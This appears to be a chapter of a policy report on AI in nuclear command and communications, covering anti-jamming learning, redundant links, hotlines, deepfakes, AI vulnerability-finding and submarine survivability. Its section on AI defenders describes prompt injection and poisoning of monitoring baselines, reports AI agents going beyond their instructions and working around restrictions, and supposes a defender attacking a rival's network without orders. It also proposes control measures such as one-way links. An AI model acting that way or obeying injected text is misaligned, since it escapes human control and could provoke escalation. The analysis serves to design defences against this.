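Much of the published research on AI against jamming uses deep Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Suppose a radio can use 16 channels. Given what it has just observed, the program estimates how well a transmission on each channel would do. It usually picks the channel with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random in case conditions have changed. A message that gets through scores 1, and a jammed one scores 0. The program then moves its estimate for that channel a little towards the score:

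new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (score − old estimate)

An estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a success or falls to 0.45 after a failure. The full method also counts the likely success of later transmissions, so the program can plan ahead. The "deep" version uses a neural network to make the estimates, because there are too many possible situations to list in a table.

*Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (2025) combines this method with a rough forecast of activity across the radio spectrum. The radio trained for 300 episodes against two jammers at once, one with a fixed pattern and one that was also learning. It reached about 95 per cent of the maximum throughput when the second jammer stopped changing its policy, but did worse the faster that jammer updated it.

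In some cases the program learns something that engineers already knew. *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk, 2026) set a drone's transmitter against a jammer that used the drone's current channel to predict which of 16 channels it would use next. The program learned to hop at random, with every channel equally likely. A jammer that can block one channel at a time then hits only 1 hop in 16. A few lines of ordinary code can produce the same behaviour. Learning is more useful against a jammer that follows a fixed pattern, because the radio can find the channels it doesn't block.

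Other experiments suggest that timing and hardware also matter. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a design for drone radios, requires a radio to leave each channel before the jammer can react. This hopping protects the link without a more advanced receiver. Retraining the receiver on jammed signals did help when the jamming covered only part of the band, but the developers had to know which kinds of jamming to include. *Jamming-Resistant AAV Communications* (2025) reports a bench test in which a receiver with two antennas kept the link working reasonably well against a jammer 40 decibels, or 10,000 times, more powerful than the sender, although the jammer transmitted only a single steady tone.

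An enemy can also use machine learning to jam communications. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026) uses programmable radios to test a defence against such jamming. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a learned anti-jamming policy may respond too slowly if the jamming changes quickly.

In a nuclear war, a radio might have to deliver one short order through jamming that the enemy had kept secret until that day, with no chance to train the program on it for 300 episodes first. The program also needs feedback on whether each transmission got through, which a submarine in hiding will not send. The whole VLF band is only 27 kilohertz wide, which leaves little room for frequency hopping. Deep Q-learning therefore looks more useful for satellite links during a long conventional war, when there is plenty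 of two-way traffic to learn from, than for sending a final order to a submarine.

### One fault in four links

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a president has four links to the submarines and that each has a 30 per cent chance of failing in an attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 99.2 per cent.

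Now suppose the same software runs all four links, and a fault in it disables them all in 5 per cent of attacks. The chance that at least one link works falls from 99.2 per cent to 94.2 per cent (0.95 × 99.2). The president is about seven times as likely to lose contact completely, although each link is as strong as before when the software works.

Engineers would install the software only if they expected it to improve the links. If it cuts each link's chance of failing from 30 to 20 per cent, the chances that at least one link works are as follows.

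| Arrangement | Shared fault in 5% of attacks | Shared fault in 1% of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No AI software on any link | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| AI software on all four links | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| AI software on three links, none on the fourth | 98.3% | 99.5% |

Putting the software on all four links does more harm than good in both columns. It would help only if the shared fault occurred in fewer than about 1 attack in 150. If the fault occurs in 1 per cent of attacks, the best arrangement is to put the software on three links and leave the fourth without it. One link then remains when the software fails, although it is the least reliable of the four when the software works.

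NORAD's chip failure in 1980 was a shared fault. To show with 95 per cent confidence that such faults occur in no more than 1 per cent of attacks, engineers would need about 300 realistic trials without one. They could run that many simulations, but these have the same weakness as simulated tests of warning software.

The links should therefore differ in their software as well as their hardware. Keeping at least one link that works without any machine-learning software, and having crews practise using it, is safer still. The thick line is the better place to introduce AI, since the thin line would still be available if the thick line failed.

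The 99.2 per cent figure is optimistic, because an enemy would try to destroy all the links at once. Hays likewise puts resilience ahead of speed, and wants systems that lose performance gradually as parts fail.

### Hotlines and CATALINK

Leaders also need to reach each other. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust the hotlines that followed. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, some of which have no direct line between their leaders or armed forces. No hotline connects several nuclear-armed states at once, according to *About CATALINK* by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit.

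Hotlines often fail for political reasons. *Securing the Signal*, from the same institute, cites China's refusal to respond after the 2023 balloon incident, and warns that governments may also use hotlines to coerce each other. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told a workshop in Geneva in February 2026 that even the most resilient military hotline fails if one side hesitates to answer. Before a crisis, each side needs to choose a person with the authority to speak.

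*Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's account of that workshop, describes an exercise with four fictional nuclear-armed countries. It began with damage to undersea cables that cut internet and secure military communications. As more systems failed, the players found it harder to tell deliberate deception from technical faults. Diplomats and go-betweens could confirm that a message was genuine, but might take too long. One exercise cannot show how real leaders would behave, but it suggests a use for AI that diagnoses failures. A government that knew a ship's anchor had cut the cable would have less reason to suspect an attack.

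CATALINK is a proposed hotline for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. It grew out of meetings at Stanford University in 2019. A study published by the Nautilus Institute (2020) stressed "radical simplicity" and the use of as few components as possible. *The CATALINK Brief* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes three parts. A leader would type a text message on a small device called the Puck. A second device, the Broker, would choose the message's route. If ordinary networks had failed, the message could travel over a worldwide mesh network, in which many radio stations relay messages on several frequencies.

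Before two leaders could exchange messages, their governments would have to meet in person to swap encryption keys. Each state would build its own equipment from a published design, using suppliers it trusted, and could inspect every line of code. The designers also plan to use mathematical proofs to check that the hardware and software do what they should. A neural network inside the device would be hard to check in this way.

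CATALINK's handheld device may be simple, but its mesh network would have to operate permanently around the world, and rival states would have to maintain it together. Switzerland and Germany, which have no nuclear weapons of their own, fund the project, and the brief still treats interest from nuclear-armed states as a future step. CATALINK might work between two willing governments before others joined, but at present it is a design with prototype code.

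Its messages would take minutes to arrive, which is fast enough for a crisis that lasts days and possibly for some false alarms. In January 1995, Russian leaders could have used it to ask Washington whether the rocket off Norway was American, but they would still have had to decide whether to believe the answer.

Hays mentions the more radical possibility of hotlines between the AI systems of rival states, to reduce the risk that machines start an escalation. Governments would need these mainly if they let their AI systems act without waiting for people, which would be far more dangerous than a slow hotline.

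### Translation, authentication and forged voices

AI could be more useful at either end of a hotline than in the link itself. A language model can translate a text message in seconds, but some terms have no exact equivalent. A program might translate the Russian *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie* simply as "deterrence" and lose the sense of active restraint that Zatsepina describes. It would be safer to send the original with the translation, let the software mark phrases with more than one plausible meaning, and have an interpreter check them.

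AI can also search a recording for signs of forgery. But it gives only a probability, and a forger can keep altering a fake until it passes a similar test. Participants in the Geneva workshop wanted cryptographic proof with every message instead. A valid key shows only that a message came from a particular device, not that the leader typed it or meant what it said.

Forgery can already reach senior politicians. A Russian prankster got through to Andrzej Duda, then president of Poland, by posing as the UN secretary-general. The Institute for Security and Technology describes this as a deepfake, a convincing imitation made with AI, though a good mimic could do the same without AI. A few weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons.

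A forged voice is unlikely to trick American crews into launching missiles, because they check a launch order against sealed codes they already hold. The greater danger is that a rival government believes a forged speech announcing an attack. When communications failed in the Geneva exercise, players considered using social media and public addresses, where forgeries are easy to spread and hard to check.

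Good forgeries also make genuine messages less believable. If a president announced on television that the country's forces were standing down, the other side might dismiss the broadcast as a fake. A short text with a valid key, sent over a separate line, would be much harder to dismiss.

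## Defending nuclear forces against cyber attack

An intruder who controls the computer that holds a valid key could use the key to send a false message, or could stop a real message from arriving. Nuclear forces also use computers for warning, planning and navigation, and a leader who suspects tampering with any of them may be more afraid to wait before acting.

### Ways into the system

Lin (2021), in *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, looks for weak points everywhere from the factories that make warheads to the links that carry launch orders. In *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin explains that an attacker needs a way to reach a computer and a flaw to exploit there. The attacker can then read secret data, alter it, or stop the computer from working. According to Russia in Global Affairs, an attacker can target either half of the always/never rule by trying to block an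 authorised launch or cause an unauthorised one.

Altered data in the warning computers could show an attack that was not happening or hide one that was. Bad data inside NORAD caused false alarms in 1979 and 1980, although no enemy had put it there. An intruder in the planning computers could change target lists or the refuelling schedules that bombers depend on. Tampering with message authentication, the check that an order is genuine, could lead crews to reject a real order. Getting them to accept a false one would be harder, because the intruder would also need the sealed codes.

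The weapons themselves run on software. The F-35 fighter, which can carry nuclear bombs, needs at least 8 million lines of code. Lin points out that a small unauthorised change to a program could make a submarine noisier and so easier to find. The United States no longer tests warheads by exploding them. Its scientists judge the warheads' reliability largely by computer simulation, so altered simulations could lead them to trust faulty warheads or doubt sound ones.

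Attackers can reach computers that have no internet connection through suppliers and maintenance crews. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, hackers hid malicious code in updates to a popular network-management program, and customers installed the updates themselves. Technicians have to load new software into a missile or submarine from another machine, which may already carry malicious code. Lin also cites a GAO finding that Pentagon testers using fairly simple tools took control of weapon systems under development and worked largely undetected.

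Senior commanders have called the cyber threat to the existing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system "fairly minimal". Lin attributes this more to the system's dedicated point-to-point lines, which have few connections to anything else, than to its age. The Pentagon plans to replace these lines with a network that uses internet protocols and shares data with conventional forces. Lin expects the new network's complexity to create at least as much risk as its extra connections. Even with the old wiring, crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 missiles for an hour in 2010 because of a badly installed circuit card.

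### Why a suspected intrusion is dangerous

Hackers use the same techniques to get into a network whether they want to copy files or disable it. Lin concludes that the victim cannot know which they intended until their code runs. A government that finds a rival's code in its command network may therefore have found either espionage or the first stage of a nuclear attack.

Finding a rival's code in nuclear systems may be only weak evidence that an attack is coming. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government finds such code in 60 per cent of weeks when the rival is preparing to attack and in 30 per cent of other weeks, because spying is common. Finding it then doubles the odds of an attack. If a crisis had already raised the chance of an attack to 1 per cent, the discovery would raise it to about 2 per cent.

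The effect on *W*, the loss from waiting, can be much larger. In the earlier example, a leader with resilient forces had a *W* of 5 and would launch only if more than 95 per cent sure of an attack. Suppose the leader now sees an even chance that the code could cut the links to the forces, which would raise *W* to 40. The expected value of *W* is then 22.5, and the launch threshold falls to 100/122.5, or 82 per cent, even if the intruder wanted only to copy documents.

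The pressure to launch early exists only while the weapons still work, because ordering a launch achieves nothing once an intruder has disabled the missiles. An intrusion into the warning computers can even encourage leaders to wait, because it gives them a reason to doubt an alarm.

A rival could exploit such doubts. In one of Lin's scenarios, a country secretly plants malicious code on some of its enemy's missiles and aircraft. During a crisis, it gives the enemy enough clues to find a few of the intrusions and says there are many more. The attacker gives up those few to make its claim about the rest believable, which partly solves the problem of threatening someone with a secret weapon. The enemy cannot tell how much of the claim is bluff. If AI could help it check every missile quickly, the threat would be much weaker.

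Someone other than a rival state may be behind an intrusion. The Arms Control Association's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), a set of slides by Lin, includes the possibility that terrorists stage an intrusion to provoke one nuclear state into attacking another.

AI could analyse captured code to work out whether it copied files or sent commands, which might calm some fears. But the analysis cannot establish what the rival will do next, because an intruder who still has access can replace spying software with something more harmful. Closing off that access reduces *W* more than analysing the code does.

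### From finding a flaw to isolating a computer

An AI defender can start by searching software for flaws. Suppose a program sets aside enough memory for a 64-character message but never checks the length of incoming messages. A longer message would overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker might be able to write it so that the computer ran part of it as instructions. A language model might notice the missing check by reading the code, and a fuzzer, which feeds a program many unusual inputs, might find it by causing a crash.

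The defender then constructs a message that triggers the flaw, to confirm that the flaw is real. It writes a patch, perhaps a single line that rejects anything over 64 characters. It resends the message to check that the patch works, and runs the program's ordinary tests to check that everything else still works. These tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. If genuine launch orders can be 70 characters long and no test includes one, the patch will block the president's order as well as the attacker's message.

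Some flaws will escape the search, so the defender also has to look for intruders. Monitoring software learns which machines each computer normally contacts, at what times, and how much data it sends. It would flag a warning computer that suddenly copied files to a maintenance terminal. This method should suit nuclear networks because much of their traffic is routine. But if the software checks a million events a day and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000, staff will have to investigate ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year, to catch perhaps one real intrusion. In a crisis, forces go on alert and officers hold more conferences, so traffic would look less normal and false alarms would probably increase.

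Once the software has found an intruder, it can block the affected computer's connections and move that computer's work to a clean machine. Isolating a healthy computer by mistake loses a bank some business, but in a nuclear command network it could cut off a radar or a link to the submarines.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tested how well AI systems could find and patch software flaws in a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that used large language models on real C and Java projects. For the 2025 final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems together found 54 (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68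 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semi-final a year earlier. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. The systems also found 18 real flaws that had not been planted, and the teams provided patches for 11 of them.

These totals combine seven systems, so a defender who used only one might have found fewer flaws. DARPA then offered prizes for using the systems on important software outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 more flaws by March 2026.

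Anthropic started a larger effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave technology companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws and write working attacks by itself. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software and keeps a public ledger of the results. The table shows the results as of 2 November, using figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

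| Stage | Number | Share of all findings |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 | 100% |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 | 19.4% |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 | 13.9% |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,083 | 13.4% |
| Marked as fixed | 217 | 0.6% |

Only about 4 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported were marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by a security company, counts 11,813 new findings but only 15 new fixes between early September and early November.

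People could not review the model's findings fast enough. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000. Some reports also wasted the maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports and analysed 34. Nineteen of those 34 described no vulnerability, and six described minor ones. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

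However, the ledger understates what the project has achieved because it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Mozilla patched 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after an audit with Mythos, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Anthropic reports that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

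Mozilla's experience is a better guide than the open-source figures to what a government could do with its own nuclear software. Mozilla controlled the code and had its own programmers to repair it, whereas Anthropic had to send reports to other people and wait. A government would still have to test each repair much more thoroughly than a browser maker does.

Little has been published about using AI to defend nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) against cyber attack. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), Scharre and Depp said that nuclear uses of AI had become a lower priority at the Pentagon, though work on AI for NC3 cyber security was continuing. There appear to be no public figures for nuclear systems comparable to those from DARPA's contest.

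### Attackers with the same models

Defenders can use AI to search their own code for flaws before an enemy does. Ed Skoudis, a security specialist quoted in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026), hopes they can clear out these flaws before attackers have equally good models. But attackers are already catching up. HotHardware reports that Google has confirmed the first real attack to use a previously unknown flaw and an exploit developed by AI.

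Suppose a program has 20 flaws and the defender's model finds 18. If an attacker uses the same model and finds the same 18, the attacker gains nothing provided the defender has fixed them all. If the defender has had time to fix only 14, the attacker can exploit the other four. An attacker who has a better model or can run more searches might also find the two flaws the defender's model missed. If that attacker has an even chance of finding each one, the chance of finding at least one is 75 per cent.

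An enemy with the same AI model is dangerous mainly when repairs are slow. In May 2026, serious flaws in open-source software took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report them more slowly, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Repairs to nuclear software are likely to take longer because a faulty one could be disastrous. Lin wants the old and new command systems to run side by side for an extended period while staff compare their outputs.

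A patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calls a patch "a complete blueprint" for an attack. Suppose a nuclear system uses commercial software and its managers need 180 days to certify each update. An attacker who can turn the public patch into a working attack in one day has 179 days to use it. A list of unpatched flaws would be just as useful to an enemy. Nick Reese of New York University raised this objection to Glasswing, telling IT Brew that its database was "a big target".

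Nuclear forces have some advantages over ordinary companies in defending against cyber attack. An attacker usually cannot obtain the special-purpose code, or rehearse on the real system without risking discovery. To support a counterforce strike, the attacker would have to disable many different systems at once and be confident that every attack would work. Defenders can use AI to undermine that confidence even if it finds only some of the flaws. Finding only some flaws is less effective against espionage, because a spy needs only one way in.

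AI will probably make it harder to disable a whole nuclear force by hacking, provided that defenders install their software patches. It is less likely to reduce the number of alarming intrusions. It may even increase the number that leaders hear about, because better monitoring would reveal intrusions that used to go unnoticed. Governments would do well to install monitoring software in peacetime, so that they learn how much spying is normal before a crisis begins.

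An AI defender would help the old hardwired systems less, and connecting one to them could destroy the isolation that protects them. The best use of AI is to search the replacement systems for flaws before they enter service. Lin recommends defining the minimum that a nuclear command system has to do, then building a simple system that does it. A small program is easier to search and repair, and developers have a better chance of proving mathematically that it is free of certain kinds of flaw.

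### The cryptographic findings and launch orders

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. An internal Claude model had found a quantum method that could outperform earlier ones on much larger versions of certain lattice problems. Two cryptographic standards rely on lattice problems being hard to solve. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures, which show who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted both to withstand future quantum computers, which could break older methods such as RSA.

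The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that the new method would take far more computing power at the sizes used in the two standards than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical (MeriTalk, *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*). Researchers quoted in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) said the quantum computer would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

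The lattice result does not let anyone forge a launch order. The public does not know which ciphers protect American orders, but a sealed code is a secret that sender and recipient share in advance, so checking it need not depend on lattices or RSA. Secret-key ciphers have also held up so far. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher, but the attack did not affect any system in use.

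Weaknesses in older cryptography matter more for equipment already in service. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's new standards. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are not publishing their methods. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called such discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", while the NSA and two other US bodies said in a joint statement that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

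Software updates may be more exposed than launch orders. A missile's computer might check a digital signature before accepting new software, and anyone able to forge that signature could install malicious code. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA warns that signature checks on firmware, the software built into a device, may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The advice covers military command and control and weapons equipment.

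Time also affects secrecy and authentication differently. An enemy can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later, which might expose old war plans. But a forged order has to pass the authentication check on the day the enemy sends it, so a method discovered ten years from now can't be used to forge orders today.

The NSA requires lattice standards for both keys and signatures at every classification level, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. If someone found a practical attack on lattices, both could fail together, much as one software fault could disable several radio links. The review group recommends combining methods with different mathematical foundations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable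 cryptography* describes one alternative signature standard, SLH-DSA, which an attack on lattices would not affect.

If every order had to carry both an ML-DSA and an SLH-DSA signature, a forger would have to break both, but a fault in either check would block a genuine order. If crews could accept either signature, a fault would do less harm, but a forger would need to break only one. Better mathematics cannot remove this conflict between the two halves of the always/never rule.

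The software that implements cryptography can also be faulty. The AI model Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, and built an attack that would let someone forge the certificates that identify websites. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a patch has since fixed the flaw. Searching for such flaws is a more immediate way to use AI to protect orders than looking for new attacks on lattices.

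### The defender as a way in

An AI defender has to read the code and activity records of many computers, and it needs permission to change the code to install repairs. An intruder who took control of the defender would gain the same access. The SolarWinds breach was dangerous for a similar reason, since customers used the company's software to manage their networks.

An attacker could also deceive the defender without taking control of it. If the attacker changed a network's traffic slowly enough, the monitoring software might learn to treat the intrusion as normal. If the defender used a language model, the attacker could use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a file that the model has to read. The attacker could also fake signs of an intrusion so that the defender isolates a healthy radio relay, and the attacker would not have to disable it.

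An AI defender might cause harm even if nobody interfered with it. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents went beyond their instructions, sometimes by working around restrictions. In a nuclear crisis, a defender told to stop an intrusion might trace it to the rival's command network and try to disable a computer there. The rival would discover an attack on its nuclear forces and have no way of knowing that the AI had acted without human orders.

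Engineers can divide the work so that no single program has all these powers. AI that searches for flaws can work on a copy of the software, disconnected from the live system, and people can test and install its patches. These steps add little delay if certification already takes weeks or months. Monitoring software can receive data over a one-way link, which would let it alert staff but not send commands back.

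Automatic isolation is harder to give up, because an intruder may do damage before anyone can respond. Fixed rules outside the AI's control could stop it from cutting the last working link to any part of the forces, or from acting on computers outside its own network. Lin also suggests an independent backup system with only the essential functions, and wants people to remain able to do a minimum set of tasks without automation. An AI defender should have no access to that backup, so that the president would still have one way to reach the forces if the AI made a mistake or was deceived.

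## The comparison with missile submarines

An order that gets through is useful only if some weapons have survived to carry it out. Since the 1960s, hiding weapons at sea has been the surest way to protect them. Most strategists regard missile submarines as stabilising because a government that trusts them does not have to rush to launch. AI that protected warnings and orders might have a similar effect, but software would be much harder for an adversary to judge than a submarine.

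### From airfields to the sea

In the early 1950s the United States relied mainly on bombers to deliver its nuclear weapons, and these stood at airfields the Soviet Union could easily locate. Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the defences planned for the bombers would be entirely ineffective against intercontinental missiles. A later RAND study predicted that the Soviet Union would have such missiles by 1960 or 1961, and concluded that a sensibly planned surprise attack could prevent any sizeable American retaliation. The first American intercontinental missiles were also vulnerable, because they stood at fixed sites and their crews had to fuel them before launch.

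Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* brought this worry to a wider public. The US Navy's answer was Polaris, a solid-fuel missile that a submerged submarine could fire. The first submarine to carry it, the USS *George Washington*, began its first patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles. An attacker who destroyed every American airfield and silo would still have had to find the submarine to prevent it from retaliating.

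The Soviet Union built a large fleet of its own later in the decade, but its boats were much less safe. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's essay on how AI might upset deterrence, describes how the US Navy tracked them. Early Soviet missiles had short ranges, so the boats had to approach the American coast, and many reached the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Navy laid underwater microphones there. Sound can travel for hundreds of miles through one layer of the deep ocean, so the microphones gave a rough position, which submarines and aircraft then narrowed down.

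In the 1980s longer-range missiles let Soviet boats stay in "bastions", waters close to home that the Soviet navy could defend. The Americans responded by towing microphones behind ships and tapping undersea cables. A commander of the US Pacific Fleet in those years said he had known where the Soviet boats were, and had an attack submarine following those at sea. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the US Navy was better at tracking submarines than people commonly acknowledge, but never good enough for a disarming first strike. Most of the evidence is still secret, but clearly being under water is not enough to keep a missile submarine safe.

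### Two fleets today

The United States has 14 Ohio-class missile submarines with 20 missiles each and keeps eight to ten of the submarines at sea, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs*. In 2024 Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimated that these submarines carried roughly 970 of about 1,770 deployed American warheads. Their *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* gives the same total for deployed warheads in February 2026.

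Britain can deliver its own warheads only from its four missile submarines, and it keeps at least one of them at sea at all times. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the British government raised its ceiling on warheads from 225 to 260 in 2021 and no longer publishes how many it has.

| | Missile submarines | Usually at sea | Share of warheads on submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
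| United States | 14 | 8 to 10 | About 55% of deployed warheads |
| Britain | 4 | At least 1 | 100% |

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists around 1,000 warheads for 12 operational American missile submarines, or about 80 each. An attacker who destroyed everything except one of these submarines would still face about 80 nuclear warheads.

### What the analogy claims

Missile submarines protect the weapons, while AI would protect early-warning systems, the communications that carry orders, and software. In both cases leaders lose less by waiting, so they do not have to act on the first alarm.

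In the threshold model, submarines lower *W*, the loss from waiting if an attack is real. AI that reroutes messages or removes flaws from command software also lowers *W*, so the comparison is fair for those uses. It does not fit AI for early warning, which improves *p*, the estimate of whether an attack is real, without changing *W*.

AI would also supplement submarines more than replace them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a submarine force has a 95 per cent chance of surviving an attack and a 60 per cent chance of receiving its orders afterwards. If the two are independent, the chance of retaliation is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57 per cent. If AI raises the chance that orders arrive to 80 per cent, the chance of retaliation rises to 76 per cent, a gain of 19 points. Now suppose a country has only exposed silos, with a 20 per cent chance that a useful number survive. The same improvement in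 communications raises its chance of retaliation from 12 to 16 per cent, a gain of only 4 points, even though this country has the greater need for reassurance.

### What an adversary can see

A rival can photograph a missile submarine in dock and watch its missile tests. The rival also knows how often its own navy has tried to follow one at sea and lost it. Those failures are persuasive evidence that the submarines are hard to track, because the rival doesn't have to rely on the other side's claims.

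It is much harder to show a rival that a command network can repair itself. Publishing the code would help an attacker look for flaws, and an assurance alone would prove nothing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) raise the same difficulty about automated launch systems in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, where they argue that states are very unlikely to share the source code and have reasons to bluff. A government could instead switch off its main communications satellites during an announced exercise and let rivals observe that its bombers and relay aircraft still responded. But a rival would know that the exercise had not tested the network against jamming, explosions or the rival's own best cyber weapons.

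This weakness matters for only part of the case for AI. Software that no rival knows about can still help prevent a launch on a false alarm. But it does little to discourage a deliberate first strike, because a rival cannot plan around protection it does not know about. It also does not relieve the rival's fear that the president might fire in a panic.

### Protection that also threatens

Although hiding a submarine endangers nobody, the missiles it carries may threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. The early Polaris missiles were accurate enough to hit cities but not hardened silos. The United States began deploying the much more accurate Trident II in 1990, which allowed its submarines to take part in a counterforce strike. Accuracy matters more than explosive power for destroying silos, because the distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of its power.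 Halving a warhead's miss distance therefore improves its chance of destroying a silo as much as making the explosion eight times more powerful.

A submarine can also fire from close to its target. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, estimates that a missile on a low, flat path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, which is less than the upper estimate of the time forces need to execute a launch order. Such submarines lower their owner's *W* but raise that of any rival that depends on silos. Submarines stabilise most when both sides have them and neither depends on weapons that the other's submarines can destroy.

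Software that reroutes messages around a broken satellite threatens nobody, so it compares well with Trident on this point. But a model that finds flaws in its owner's command system could also find them in a rival's. The overlap between defensive and offensive uses is most worrying in sensors, because software that picks faint signals out of noise can help identify a missile launch or find a hidden submarine.

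### How the protection fails, and how long it lasts

A large submarine fleet usually fails gradually. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each boat, and the chances are independent, it has about a 39 per cent chance of finding all nine that the United States might have at sea, compared with 90 per cent for Britain's single boat at sea. For a small power, one discovery can remove the whole deterrent. A new method of detection, or a spy who sold the patrol plans, could have the same effect on a large fleet.

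Software tends to fail all at once, as with the shared fault in the earlier example of four radio links. Distance already gives submarines some variety, but governments have to design it into software.

A quiet submarine can keep its advantage for decades, because the physics of the ocean does not change and a rival has to invent a better way of searching. But replacing a fleet is slow. Kristensen and Korda report that the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines is about 17 months late, so the Navy may have to extend the lives of up to five old boats. Defensive software, by contrast, can become outdated as soon as an attacker obtains a better model, but its owners can sometimes replace it in days. Replacement takes longer in nuclear systems because of the testing.

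A country may not notice that its missile submarines or command networks have lost their protection. A submarine's own propulsion noise can prevent its crew from hearing a boat that is following it, and an intruder in a command network will also try to avoid detection.

### Could AI find the submarines?

The most serious objection to the analogy is that AI might undo the protection submarines already provide. Shanahan says it would be especially destabilising if states made widespread use of AI to detect and continuously monitor each other's nuclear forces. If a government no longer believed its submarines or mobile missiles would survive an attack, it would have more reason to strike first. The danger would grow if either side had also automated parts of its decision-making.

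Pimpale offers the fullest account of how this might happen. In the scenario, set in the mid-2030s, either the United States or China has a large lead in AI and uses it to design and build military equipment far more cheaply. In peacetime, most of a rival's missiles, bombers and docked submarines are at known locations. The attacker would need to find only the few submarines at sea, and could combine several methods to do so.

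- Radar satellites could look for the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, even at night or through cloud.
- Satellites could shine lasers into the sea and time the reflections. This can reveal a stationary boat, but only within about 200 metres of the surface and under a clear sky.
- Very sensitive magnetometers could detect a steel hull. Pimpale cites a Chinese device from 2017 with a range of 6 kilometres.
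- Underwater drones could search for boats and then follow them.

AI would combine the readings and steer the drones. Pimpale also considers detecting neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and no hull can block, but this depends on speculative physics. He concedes that no country can find all of another's submarines today and that none of these methods would be decisive alone. He estimates that a country with a big enough lead in AI could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years.

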